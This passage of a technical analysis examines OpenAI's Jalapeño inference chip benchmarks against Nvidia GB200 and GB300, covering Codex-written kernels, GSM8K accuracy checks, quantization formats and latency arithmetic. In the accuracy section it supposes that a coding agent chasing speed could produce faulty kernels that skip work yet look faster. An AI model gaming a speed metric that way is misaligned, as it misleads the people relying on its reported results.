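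That control makes the programming laborious. Some kernels are about 3,000 lines long, and OpenAI uses correctness checks and a custom debugging tool to catch errors. Engineers can test their code on a simulator whose predictions come within 5 percent of the real hardware, according to Shan and colleagues. OpenAI has combined the steps of the decode loop into one large kernel that stays on the chip, so the system doesn't wait for the host processor before each step.

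OpenAI gave much of this work to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI reports that its team used Codex with the model GPT-Astra to get high performance within two months from three open-weight models that had not been in Jalapeño's original production plan. DeepSeek R1 was the hardest kind of case because OpenAI had no MLA kernels before this test. Shan and colleagues report that Codex wrote them without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. People had been more closely involved in earlier kernel work.

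AI-written code ran selected attention and expert blocks of GPT-OSS 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than existing code by OpenAI's experts. OpenAI points out that this speedup doesn't apply to the whole model. If those blocks took up half the running time, for example, the whole model would run only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster.

The software was still improving quickly when OpenAI published. Shan and colleagues reported that throughput more than doubled at some speeds per user in under two weeks. In *OpenAI Jalapeño: The Architectural Decisions Behind Its Inference Efficiency*, the chip-analysis firm TechInsights (2026) called the software's immaturity a weak point. Both observations suggest that A0 could do better than the published curves.

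### The accuracy check

For all three models, Shan and colleagues confirmed that Jalapeño's scores on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that InferenceX uses, were on par with those of Nvidia chips. The speed tests can't reveal a loss of accuracy, because nobody can judge a model's answers to random prompts. A faulty kernel that skipped an expert or ignored part of the prompt could even look faster than a correct one. This is a real risk when an AI agent aiming for speed has just written thousands of lines of code. Rounding to 4 bits also increases speed but lowers quality, so a vendor that rounded more of the model than its competitors would have an unfair advantage.

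A model with a broken attention kernel would fail most GSM8K problems, but small losses are much harder to see on such an easy test, as AMD's tests of MXFP4 conversions show:

| Model | Test | Original | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | GSM8K | 95.81 | 93.95 |
| DeepSeek R1 | AIME 2024 | 78.0 | 69.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | AIME 2024 | 88.00 | 85.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | GPQA Diamond | 79.90 | 79.34 |
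| DeepSeek R1 0528 | MATH-500 | 97.06 | 97.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GSM8K | 94.90 | 93.6 |
| Kimi K3 | GSM8K | 96.82 | 96.36 |

The first two rows come from AMD's *DeepSeek-R1-MXFP4*. AMD later tested version 0528, averaging ten runs of each test. The last two rows come from AMD's *DeepSeek V4 Pro MXFP4* and AMD's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8*. AIME is a difficult maths competition for American high-school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

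In the first conversion of R1, the GSM8K score fell by less than two points while the AIME score fell by more than eight. The exact size of the AIME drop is uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so eight points are about two and a half problems. For version 0528, which InferenceX uses, the AIME score fell by only three points and the other two scores barely changed. Careful conversion to MXFP4 therefore seems to lower R1's accuracy only slightly, but a careless conversion could lower it much more without an obvious change on GSM8K.

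It also matters how close the "on par" scores were. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and at scores near 95 percent, chance can easily produce a one-point difference between two runs. A two-point drop would be hard to distinguish from noise, yet a drop of that size in AMD's first R1 conversion increased the number of wrong answers by more than 40 percent. The test also can't reliably distinguish older models from newer ones. The original R1 scored slightly higher than the much newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in AMD's tests, although the two tests may have used different settings.

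GSM8K also covers only one kind of task. *GSQ* (2026), a paper on compressing models, reduced most of Kimi K2.5's expert weights from 4 bits to 2. The compressed model stayed close to the original on AIME 2025 and did better on MATH-500, but its score on GPQA Diamond fell. The compression also affected its performance more on the longest texts. GSM8K's problems are a few sentences long, while the speed test used 8,000-token prompts, so the check would probably miss an error that appears only with long prompts.

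OpenAI could have used harder tests. NVIDIA checks its 4-bit version of R1 on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2024 and several others, including programming tests. Running the same set on Jalapeño would show whether the two chips were serving equally good versions of the model. The GSM8K result makes it unlikely that broken code or very crude rounding explains Jalapeño's speed, but it doesn't rule out a small difference in quality.

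### The age of the models

When OpenAI published, R1 0528 was 15 months old, GPT-OSS was a year old and Kimi K2.5 was seven months old. Shan and colleagues object that none of them is at the frontier of open models. They say Nvidia and AMD have already published results for the larger models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 on AgentX, a workload of long coding sessions. They argue that larger and newer models are harder to get running on a new chip, though they acknowledge that the models OpenAI chose aren't small.

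Kimi K3 should fit in the memory of a single tray of eight Jalapeño chips. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, nearly three times as many as K2.5. At 4.25 bits each, its weights would take up about 1.5 TB, and the tray has almost 1.9 TB. It is less certain how soon it would run fast, because new models often bring new operations, each of which needs a fast kernel. A chip that runs R1 well may take weeks or months to run a newer design as well. OpenAI's quick work on MLA is encouraging, but MLA was already well documented and other engineers had published fast versions for GPUs.

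Jalapeño's win on R1 also shows more about the chip than a win on a newly released model would have. Nvidia's engineers had been tuning R1 for InferenceX since 2025, so Jalapeño had to beat mature software. On a new model, the result can depend mainly on who fixes their software first. When DeepSeek V4 launched, Nvidia's own serving engine, TensorRT-LLM, did not work well for it, and SemiAnalysis had to repair part of the engine's code.

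OpenAI responds to doubts about larger models by saying that Jalapeño's lead "widened further" on its own frontier models in internal tests, which it takes as a sign that the architecture becomes more valuable as workloads grow. It published no figures, model sizes or baseline, so outsiders can't check the claim. The public results don't show the same trend. Jalapeño's lead over GB300 was smaller on Kimi K2.5 than on DeepSeek R1 in both peak throughput (1.5 times compared with 1.7) and latency (3.4 times compared with 3.6), even though Kimi has more total parameters. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Kimi uses slightly fewer parameters per token, so OpenAI may still be right about much larger models.

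Something other than size could also explain a wider lead on OpenAI's own models. In OpenAI's June announcement of the chip, Ho said the team had designed it with detailed advice from OpenAI's researchers, around the kernels and serving patterns that matter most for frontier models. Jalapeño may therefore suit OpenAI's models better than GB300 does. That would be valuable to OpenAI, which will run them on the chip, but it wouldn't mean that Jalapeño has a larger lead on big models from other companies.

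## The Nvidia results used as the baseline

OpenAI almost certainly took the Nvidia figures from InferenceX's public results and did not run the racks itself. ServeTheHome reports from the methodology slide that OpenAI measured Jalapeño against the July 2026 Pareto frontier, the best results on InferenceX at the time. Some press coverage implies otherwise. Mboizi (2026) wrote of "the Nvidia Blackwell systems tested" in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño Benchmark Promises Faster, Cheaper AI*, and TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* called the results "still OpenAI's numbers". OpenAI wrote only that it compared Jalapeño with leading commercially available systems, which is consistent with either account.

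The figures support ServeTheHome's version. For Kimi K2.5, OpenAI gives GB300's top speed for one user as 182.46 tokens per second. The public curves for B200 and GB300 in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* cover speeds from 24 to 182. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's peak of 44,960 tokens per second per kilowatt works out at about 53,950 tokens per second per GB200 GPU. SemiAnalysis lists 49,784 per GPU at 87 tokens per second per user and 52,037 at 78. Extending that line to 70 gives about 54,000. Shan and colleagues also recognised one of the baseline points, GB200's run with a single open request. They put Jalapeño's throughput at more than 50 times that run's, which matches OpenAI's published ratio of 53.7.

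OpenAI's baseline for DeepSeek R1 is harder to match to the public results. SemiAnalysis lists 5,394 tokens per second per GPU for GB300 at 162 tokens per second per user, while OpenAI's baseline has about 165 tokens per second per GPU at 169 tokens per second per user. The public curve also continues past 231 tokens per second per user, well beyond the fastest speed in OpenAI's baseline. The public curve almost certainly includes runs with multi-token prediction, which OpenAI left out of its main comparison.

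If the Nvidia results are public InferenceX entries, the engineers who tuned them wanted Nvidia's hardware to do well, so OpenAI could not have made the GB300 look slow by running it badly. However, OpenAI did choose which entries to plot.

### The racks, and how much of them an entry uses

GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 each hold 72 GPUs, in 18 trays of four. Switches connect every GPU to all the others over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed link. SemiAnalysis lists each GPU's connection at 900 GB/s in each direction, 1.5 times the bandwidth a Jalapeño chip has within its rack. The two Nvidia racks have the same links and the same memory bandwidth per GPU. GB300 has more memory and more 4-bit compute, but neither speeds up token generation much for a single user.

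On DeepSeek R1, GB300's throughput per GPU was higher than GB200's by 9 percent at 93 tokens per second per user, 29 percent at 162 and 5 percent at 231. Its lead is larger with longer prompts. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) reported 1.53 times GB200's throughput with prompts of 128,000 tokens, sixteen times the length OpenAI used.

An InferenceX entry usually uses only part of a rack. In asb's table, the GB200 runs for DeepSeek R1 used between 28 and 48 of the rack's 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis divides by the number of GPUs in use, so idle ones don't lower the score.

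For the GPT-OSS baseline, the published figures work out to nine GPUs at the fast end. One request of 8,294 tokens took 1.80 seconds, or about 4,600 tokens per second. OpenAI's baseline at that point is 427 tokens per second per kilowatt, or 512 tokens per second per GPU, and 4,600 divided by 512 is about nine. The split could have been one GPU for prefill and eight for decode, since the whole model fits on one GPU, but other splits are possible.

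The same calculation gives 8.4 GPUs per open request for DeepSeek R1 and 9.3 for Kimi K2.5. Those ratios could mean one request on a group of eight or nine GPUs, or four requests on about 36. The public Kimi curve suggests the larger group. At 103 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis estimates about 68 open requests on GB300. Combined with the throughput of 1,685 tokens per second per GPU, that estimate implies roughly 36 GPUs, or half a rack.

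### The likely entries

Engineers typically run Nvidia's racks with Dynamo, Nvidia's software for coordinating a serving engine across many machines. The table lists the most likely configuration behind each baseline.

| | GPT-OSS 120B on GB200 | DeepSeek R1 on GB300 | Kimi K2.5 on GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | TensorRT-LLM with Dynamo | TensorRT-LLM or SGLang | vLLM with Dynamo |
| Separate prefill and decode | Yes, in at least some runs | Probably | Probably |
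| Layout for high throughput | Unknown | Probably wide expert parallelism | Probably wide expert parallelism |
| GPUs per open request at top speed | About 9 | About 8 | About 9 |
| 4-bit format | Probably MXFP4 | Probably NVFP4 | Probably NVFP4 |
| Date of runs | 7 January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

The GPT-OSS entry is the best documented. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on GB200 NVL72* lists 34 configurations, all of which SemiAnalysis ran on the same day in January. The GPT-OSS results in the "July 2026 frontier" were therefore already half a year old in July, and more than seven months old when OpenAI presented its comparison.

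The source for the Kimi engine is SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, which covers a later version that shares InferenceX's charts with K2.5. For DeepSeek R1, a summary of InferenceX version 2 on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki mentions SGLang and TensorRT-LLM on the racks, with disaggregation and wide expert parallelism. Wide expert parallelism spreads a model's experts over more chips than the eight OpenAI used for GPT-OSS. SemiAnalysis describes GB200 entries that spread the decode phase over up to 32 GPUs for R1 and 16 for Kimi. GB300 has the same links, so its entries probably look similar.

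The baselines therefore probably had the benefit of disaggregation, which Jalapeño did without.

### NVFP4 and MXFP4

OpenAI labels its DeepSeek and Kimi charts "MXFP4", but that label probably describes only the Jalapeño runs. SemiAnalysis's GPU pages list the precision as "fp4", which covers more than one format. Its article on Kimi K2.5 on GB200 names NVFP4, which SemiAnalysis defines as Nvidia's own 4-bit format for Blackwell chips. LMSYS also used an NVFP4 version of R1 on GB300. For GPT-OSS, however, both chips probably used the same weights, because OpenAI released them in MXFP4.

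NVFP4 uses the same 4-bit values as MXFP4, but it has one scale for every 16 weights instead of 32, and its scales don't have to be powers of two. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.070. NVFP4 can use a scale near 0.0117, so that the largest 4-bit value, 6, represents almost exactly 0.070. The closest MXFP4 scales are 1/128, which can represent weights only up to 0.047, and 1/64, which goes up to 0.094. With 1/64, the nearest 4-bit value is 4, so the weight is stored as 4/64, or 0.0625, an error of 11 percent.

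NVFP4's finer scales take more memory, about 4.5 bits per weight compared with 4.25 for MXFP4, so the chip has to read about 6 percent more weight data. Jalapeño's format, MXFP4, is slightly faster to read and probably slightly less accurate. The difference in reading is too small to explain Jalapeño's lead of 1.5 times or more.

### Why GPT-OSS has no GB300 result

InferenceX probably had no GB300 result for GPT-OSS in July 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* ranks only Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI355X. GB300's absence is weak evidence, because GB200 is also missing despite having 34 configurations. SemiAnalysis compares systems at 50 tokens per second per user and leaves out any without a measurement at that speed, and GB200's public curve seems to start near 70.

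The dates are better evidence. SemiAnalysis ran GPT-OSS on GB200 in early January, and the first GB300 results appeared with version 2 in February. By then, InferenceX's contributors were turning to larger models. OpenAI may simply have used the newest Nvidia rack it could find a result for.

The cloud company Lambda ran GPT-OSS on one GB300 tray for MLPerf and reached 60,220 tokens per second with four GPUs, which it estimated was 1.29 times the throughput of four B200s. If GB300 had the same advantage over GB200, its throughput per kilowatt would be only about 1.11 times as high, because it is rated at 1,400 watts per GPU and GB200 at 1,200 (1.29 × 1,200 ÷ 1,400). Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput per kilowatt would then fall from 1.9 times to about 1.7 times. The true effect is probably smaller, because GB200's GPUs have a higher power limit than the B200s in Lambda's estimate.

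### Whether GB300 was the right opponent

OpenAI's slide also listed AMD's MI355X at 1,400 watts, but the charts in its post compare Jalapeño only with Nvidia. Leaving AMD out didn't make Jalapeño look better. On GPT-OSS at 127 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis lists 19,134 tokens per second for each MI355X, about half of GB200's 39,042, and the MI355X has the higher power rating.

The choice of Nvidia system matters more. GB300 is the newest Blackwell system, but it doesn't always have the highest throughput per kilowatt. The table shows SemiAnalysis's throughput for the Kimi K2 family divided by each package's power rating, the same method OpenAI uses. The ratings for GB200, GB300 and MI355X come from OpenAI's slide, and the rating for B200 comes from Nvidia.

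| System | Package rating | Tokens per second per kW at 50 tokens per second per user | At 103 tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 1,400 W | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 3,830 | 1,290 |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 3,450 | 1,590 |
| MI355X | 1,400 W | 2,020 | Not available |

Among Nvidia's systems, GB300 does the most work per kilowatt at 50 tokens per second per user, but at 103 the ordinary eight-GPU B200 server does about a third more than GB300. This is because the large rack helps less when there are few users, and GB300's extra power adds little speed. A frontier across all Nvidia systems would therefore be higher than the GB300 curve in the middle of the speed range, and Jalapeño's lead there would be smaller than in OpenAI's chart. The headline ratio for peak throughput comes from the low-speed end of the range, where GB300 is the right comparison.

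The DeepSeek R1 results have the same problem to a lesser degree. GB200 delivered 7 percent more throughput per kilowatt than GB300 at 93 tokens per second per user and 11 percent more at 231, but GB300 was 10 percent ahead at 162. These figures probably include multi-token prediction, so they can't be applied directly to OpenAI's baseline.

### How a software frontier ages

An InferenceX curve shows a chip's performance with the software available on a given day, and results can improve without a change in hardware, as they did in both of these cases. GB200's results jumped between 15 and 21 December 2025 after engineers added new configurations, according to the notes on Muxup, asb's website. On 16 B200 GPUs, SGLang 0.5.6 raised DeepSeek R1's throughput at low concurrency from 508 to 907 tokens per second per GPU.

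GB300 has also improved. In the April 2026 MLPerf results, its score for DeepSeek R1 under server conditions was 2.77 times its score six months earlier, according to a summary of an Nvidia post by the news aggregator daily.dev. Nvidia credited disaggregation, wide expert parallelism and multi-token prediction, among other changes. OpenAI's baseline excludes multi-token prediction, so the full gain would not apply to it.

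The GPT-OSS baseline is the most likely to be out of date, because nobody seems to have rerun GB200 on this model after 7 January. The previous winter, about a month's work raised GB200's peak on DeepSeek R1 by 20 percent. If seven months of tuning had done the same on GPT-OSS, Jalapeño's lead would have been about 1.6 times instead of 1.9 times.

It is less clear whether newer GB300 results existed for the other two models when OpenAI spoke in late August. The newest result in the Kimi K2 family ranking is from 7 August, but SemiAnalysis doesn't say which of the five systems it belongs to. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B200* includes runs up to 6 August and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* includes runs up to 25 July, but both cover eight-GPU servers, not the GB300 rack.

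Work on Nvidia's racks had largely moved to newer models by then. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* lists runs from 7 to 21 August on AgentX, the workload of long coding sessions. On the same workload, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* shows GB300 reaching almost five times the throughput per GPU of B200 at 110 tokens per second per user, a far bigger gap than on OpenAI's short requests. SemiAnalysis has since marked its 8k/1k chart for the Kimi K2 family as deprecated. Nvidia's engineers now have little reason to improve the results that OpenAI beat, so those results may not improve even if the hardware could do better.

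### TileRT and the low-latency end

The GPU baselines have the most room for improvement at high speeds per user. Eight GB300 GPUs can read DeepSeek R1's active weights in about 0.3 milliseconds, but the shortest time between tokens in OpenAI's baseline is 5.90 milliseconds, so most of the delay must come from something other than memory bandwidth.

Nvidia's results depend partly on software. In a result from 10 August 2026, reported in its *InferenceX Articles*, SemiAnalysis found that TileRT, an open-source decode engine for Nvidia GPUs, reached up to 500 tokens per second for one user on a single server with eight B200 GPUs. The test used GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. SemiAnalysis described this as about three times faster than GB300 with ordinary engines.

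An ordinary engine runs each decode step as a long series of kernels. The GPU must start and finish each one, synchronise its parts and write intermediate results to memory before the next kernel can begin. These delays take up most of the time when there is only one user, though they are small compared with the useful work when there are hundreds. TileRT compiles the whole decode process into one kernel that stays on the GPU, where some groups of threads fetch data while others calculate or communicate. It can also give whole GPUs different jobs. For GLM-5.1, a later version, one GPU selects which earlier tokens matter and the other seven compute the attention.

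OpenAI uses the same idea in Jalapeño's decode loop, so OpenAI's low-latency results compare Jalapeño running a single large kernel with GPUs that were probably running ordinary inference engines.

The factor of three needs some care, because SemiAnalysis's detailed results give a different ratio for each workload and precision:

| Workload | TileRT on B200, 8-bit | Best ordinary 4-bit result | Best ordinary 8-bit result |
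|---|---|---|---|
| 8k/1k | 340 | 181.4 (GB300) | 113.6 (B300) |
| 1k/1k | 494.2 | 256.3 | 136.3 |

All figures are tokens per second for one user. On OpenAI's workload, TileRT was 1.9 times faster than GB300, even though TileRT read twice as many bits per weight and the GB300 run used multi-token prediction. The threefold lead was over B300, with both at 8-bit precision.

If GB300's speed on DeepSeek R1 rose by the same factor, from 169 to about 320 tokens per second, Jalapeño's 700 would be 2.2 times as fast instead of 4.1 times. This is only an illustration, because GLM-5 is a different model with a different kind of attention, and SemiAnalysis doesn't specify whether TileRT also drafted tokens ahead. If it did, part of its speed would not apply to a comparison with ordinary decoding.

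TileRT also gives up a lot of throughput for its speed. Each decode server handles one request at a time, and throughput was 160 tokens per second per GPU. GB300 with an ordinary engine processed about 240 tokens per second per GPU while serving twelve requests at 154 tokens per second each. OpenAI reports 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt for Jalapeño on R1 at 169 tokens per second per user, a combination of speed and throughput that TileRT doesn't approach.

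The engine supports few models because engineers have to plan the whole schedule again for each new architecture. It runs GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but none of the three models in OpenAI's test. Xiaomi and Z.ai already use it for paid high-speed services. Nvidia hardware can answer a few users much faster than the July frontier suggests if someone has written the software for the model they are using.

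## Reading the published figures, model by model

OpenAI published four pairs of numbers for each model, all from ordinary decoding. The table lists Jalapeño's number first in each pair. The Nvidia system is GB200 for GPT-OSS and GB300 for the other two models. The ratios in brackets are OpenAI's, and some differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded figures.

| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
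|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput, in mixed tokens per second per kW | 85,448 v 44,960 (1.9×) | 19,641 v 11,781 (1.7×) | 18,195 v 11,862 (1.5×) |
| End-to-end latency | 1.03 v 1.80 s (1.7×) | 1.65 v 5.99 s (3.6×) | 1.56 v 5.31 s (3.4×) |
| Shortest time between tokens (TBT) | 0.69 v 1.87 ms (2.7×) | 1.43 v 5.90 ms (4.1×) | 1.44 v 5.48 ms (3.8×) |
| Throughput per kW at the Nvidia system's shortest TBT | 22,935 v 427 (53.7×) | 12,258 v 118 (104.3×) | 6,744 v 120 (56.1×) |

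### Where each figure sits on the curve

Systems reach peak throughput at low speeds per user, which for GB200 on GPT-OSS was roughly 70 tokens per second. OpenAI writes that it evaluates systems "at a matched user experience", but this row compares each system's highest throughput regardless of speed per user. If Jalapeño's users got slower answers at its peak than GB200's did, its lead at equal speed would be smaller than 1.9. That doesn't seem to be a problem for GPT-OSS, because Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño's throughput per megawatt is nearly twice that of GB200's best point at the same speed per user. Neither they nor OpenAI give the equivalent figure for the other two models.

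The latency and time-between-tokens (TBT) figures both come from the fast end of the range, but possibly from different runs. In asb's files, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens, GB200 gave each user 275 tokens per second with four concurrent requests and 248 with eight. But a whole request took 4.0 seconds with four concurrent requests and 3.9 seconds with eight.

For the last row, OpenAI compared the two systems' throughput at the fastest speed the Nvidia system reached for any user.

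Jalapeño's throughput also falls as the speed for each user rises. On DeepSeek R1 it processes 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt at its peak and 12,258 when each user receives 169 tokens per second. At 700 tokens per second for a single user, it would process at most about 900 tokens per second per kilowatt. An operator who wants the 1.65-second answer therefore gives up at least 95 percent of the peak throughput.

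### The ratios of 54, 104 and 56

The ratios in the last row are so large mostly because the number OpenAI divided by is so small. The fastest point on the Nvidia curve is also the least efficient one. For GPT-OSS it is a run with one open request, and for the other two models it has about one open request for every eight or nine GPUs. Comparing each system with its own peak shows how much throughput it has lost by then:

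| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per user | 535 | 169 | 182 |
| Nvidia system, share of its own peak | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Jalapeño, share of its own peak | 27% | 62% | 37% |

At these speeds, the Nvidia systems have lost 99 percent of their peak throughput, while Jalapeño is still in the middle of its range because it can go much faster. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's peak throughput is 1.67 times GB300's. Jalapeño keeps 62.4 percent of its peak and GB300 keeps 1.0 percent, so the ratio rises to about 104 (1.67 × 62.4 / 1.0). GB300's throughput is almost the same on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 (118 and 120), so the ratio is nearly twice as high on DeepSeek R1 only because Jalapeño keeps more of its throughput on that model.

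In the DeepSeek baseline, each open request occupies GPUs rated at about 12 kilowatts in total. Jalapeño chips with the same total rating could serve about a hundred people at that speed. That would be an advantage for a company selling very fast answers, but few companies would run GB300 this way. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs MI300X* lists 12,350 tokens per second per GPU at 5.2 cents per million tokens, which implies a cost of about $2.30 per GPU per hour. At that hourly cost, a million tokens would cost about $3.90 at the fastest point in OpenAI's baseline, where each GPU processes only 165 tokens per second, and about 4 cents at the baseline's peak throughput.

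Jalapeño's lead shrinks quickly at slower speeds. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's appendix gives no numbers between the peak and 535 tokens per second per user. But throughput on a frontier only falls as speed rises, so at any speed below 535, Jalapeño must process between 22,935 and 85,448 tokens per second per kilowatt. The GB200 figures below are from SemiAnalysis, divided by the package rating of 1.2 kilowatts, except for the last row, which is OpenAI's baseline.

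| Tokens per second per user | Requests open on GB200 | GB200 throughput per kW | Jalapeño's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | about 343 | 27,900 | at most 3.1× |
| 243 | about 56 | 16,300 | 1.4× to 5.3× |
| 330 | about 17 | 7,400 | 3.1× to 11.5× |
| 535 | 1 | 427 | 53.7× |

Even at 330 tokens per second, which is very fast for one user, the lead is at most 11.5 times. From that row to the last, GB200's speed per user rises about 60 percent while its throughput falls 94 percent. The ratio of 54 is correct for the last row, but it would badly mislead someone planning an ordinary service.

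Comparing speeds at equal throughput is more useful. At a throughput of 22,935 tokens per second per kilowatt of rated power, GB200 gives each user about 190 tokens per second, by interpolation. Jalapeño gives each user 535, which is about 2.8 times as fast.

For DeepSeek R1, the ratio of 104 also depends heavily on the decoding method. At 167 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis lists 4,744 tokens per second per GPU for GB300, with about 181 requests open. That is 29 times the throughput in OpenAI's baseline at almost the same speed. Multi-token prediction is the likely reason, since SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72* explains that its comparison pages use the best configuration available, which may include speculative decoding. Against this result, Jalapeño's ratio falls to about 3.6.

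In the same row, Jalapeño processes 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt while giving each DeepSeek user 169 tokens per second. That throughput is higher than GB300's peak of 11,781 in OpenAI's baseline. OpenAI says that Jalapeño makes "fast-mode" answers as efficient as "batched" ones used to be. This is true on DeepSeek R1 with ordinary decoding, but Jalapeño falls short on the other models. At the Nvidia system's top speed, its throughput is 51 percent of GB200's peak on GPT-OSS and 57 percent of GB300's on Kimi K2.5.

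### Reconstructing the latency

As with Kimi K2.5, the DeepSeek R1 figures don't fit answers of 1,024 tokens. On GB300, the 1,023 gaps between tokens, at 5.90 milliseconds each, would add up to 6.04 seconds, more than the published total latency of 5.99 seconds. Unless the gap and latency figures come from different runs or statistics, the average length of 922 tokens is the one to use.

At that length, decoding takes 921 × 5.90 milliseconds, or 5.43 seconds, on GB300, which leaves about 0.56 seconds for the first token. On Jalapeño, decoding takes 1.32 seconds, which leaves about 0.33 seconds. The table shows the same calculation for all three models. The last column is estimated because OpenAI didn't publish the time to first token.

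| Model and system | Published latency | Decoding 922 tokens | Estimated time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, Jalapeño | 1.03 s | 0.64 s | 0.39 s |
| GPT-OSS, GB200 | 1.80 s | 1.72 s | 0.08 s |
| DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño | 1.65 s | 1.32 s | 0.33 s |
| DeepSeek R1, GB300 | 5.99 s | 5.43 s | 0.56 s |
| Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño | 1.56 s | 1.33 s | 0.23 s |
| Kimi K2.5, GB300 | 5.31 s | 5.05 s | 0.26 s |

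The estimates are sensitive to answer length. If a run had only ten requests, their average could easily be 20 tokens away from 922. That would change the estimate for DeepSeek R1 by about 0.12 seconds on GB300 and 0.03 on Jalapeño. The difference between 0.23 and 0.26 seconds on Kimi K2.5 is therefore too small to mean anything.

The GPT-OSS result is harder to dismiss. Jalapeño seems to have taken about five times as long as GB200 to produce the first token. Even if every answer had the minimum length of about 820 tokens, the first token would have taken 0.46 seconds on Jalapeño and 0.27 on GB200. Jalapeño's shortest latency and shortest TBT may come from different runs, but none of its runs finished in less than 1.03 seconds. With answers of average length, the run with 0.69 milliseconds between tokens must therefore have taken at least about 0.4 seconds to produce its first token.

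This explains why Jalapeño's TBT on GPT-OSS is 2.7 times shorter but its latency is only 1.7 times lower. If Jalapeño's wait had been 0.08 seconds, like GB200's, it would have finished in about 0.72 seconds, 2.5 times faster than GB200. A Jalapeño user receives about 900 tokens per second over the whole request (922 ÷ 1.03), below the 1,459 that OpenAI quotes for decoding alone.

On these estimates, GB200 would finish GPT-OSS answers shorter than about 270 tokens before Jalapeño, unless Jalapeño has another setting with a shorter wait. OpenAI stresses low latency for agents because they take many steps in sequence, and some of those steps produce only a short command. But an agent's server can usually reuse most of the prompt from its cache, which would shorten the wait on both systems.

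Jalapeño's wait for the first token on GPT-OSS is more likely due to poorly tuned prefill software than to a lack of computing power, and OpenAI could probably fix the software without changing the chip. Running an average prompt of 7,373 tokens through GPT-OSS's 5.1 billion active parameters takes about 75 trillion operations. A single chip working at half of Jalapeño's rated peak could do that in about 11 milliseconds, which is too short to explain the wait. Kimi K2.5 uses six times as many parameters per token, yet its first token seems to have arrived sooner.

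### Why the gap is widest with few users

Memory bandwidth limits decoding speed, but neither system gets close to that limit with one user. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, which take up about 20 GB at slightly more than 4 bits each. The limits in the table assume that the chips split the reading of these parameters equally, run at their full rated bandwidth and do nothing else. They leave out the KV cache, which is small for one user of this model. The table includes both likely layouts for Jalapeño and assumes eight GPUs for GB300.

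| | Total bandwidth | Limit, tokens per second | Achieved | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, 8 GPUs | 64 TB/s | 3,200 | 169 | 5% |
| Jalapeño, 8 chips | 123 TB/s | 6,200 | 700 | 11% |
| Jalapeño, 32 chips | 493 TB/s | 24,600 | 700 | 3% |

SemiAnalysis did a similar calculation for GLM-5 on eight B200s and found a limit of 3,047 tokens per second. It wrote that GPUs fall far short of this limit in practice.

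Jalapeño's newer HBM4 memory explains very little of its fourfold lead over GB300 in speed for a single user, though it may well help at high throughput. If Nvidia doubled GB300's memory bandwidth and changed nothing else, it would save only about 0.16 of the 5.90 milliseconds per token, or less than 3 percent. Shan and colleagues consider the comparison with Blackwell somewhat unfair because of this memory difference and because they see Jalapeño's real competitor as Nvidia's Rubin, which also has HBM4.

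Delays that recur in every layer take up most of the time. Dividing the shortest TBT by the number of layers gives the average time per layer. NVIDIA's *Pushing Latency Boundaries*, which describes tuning DeepSeek R1 on B200 GPUs, reports that the model has 61 main layers, the same number as Kimi K2.5.

| | Layers | Active parameters | Jalapeño, time per layer | Nvidia, time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
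| GPT-OSS 120B | 36 | 5.1 billion | 19 µs | 52 µs |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 37 billion | 23 µs | 97 µs |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61 | 32 billion | 24 µs | 90 µs |

DeepSeek R1 uses seven times as many parameters per token as GPT-OSS, but Jalapeño takes only about 20 percent longer per layer to run it. The difference would be far larger if most of that time went to reading weights or doing arithmetic. The Nvidia systems take almost twice as long per layer on the two bigger models as on GPT-OSS. Part of that increase may come from differences in attention and in the serving engines, so it can't all be attributed to the hardware.

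GPUs spend some of this time starting and synchronising kernels and exchanging results between chips. Each memory fetch also has a delay before the first byte arrives, however much data follows. According to SemiAnalysis, GPU memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation, but this delay hasn't improved.

OpenAI designed Jalapeño to shorten these delays. Each group of cores has its own nearby memory, and a separate network synchronises the groups, according to Shan and colleagues. Each core has a cache and can work on later instructions while an earlier one waits for data, whereas other accelerators typically rely on software to move data into place. The disadvantage is that kernels must request data early enough, and good timing is hard to work out. Shan and colleagues expect Codex to find it with little human help.

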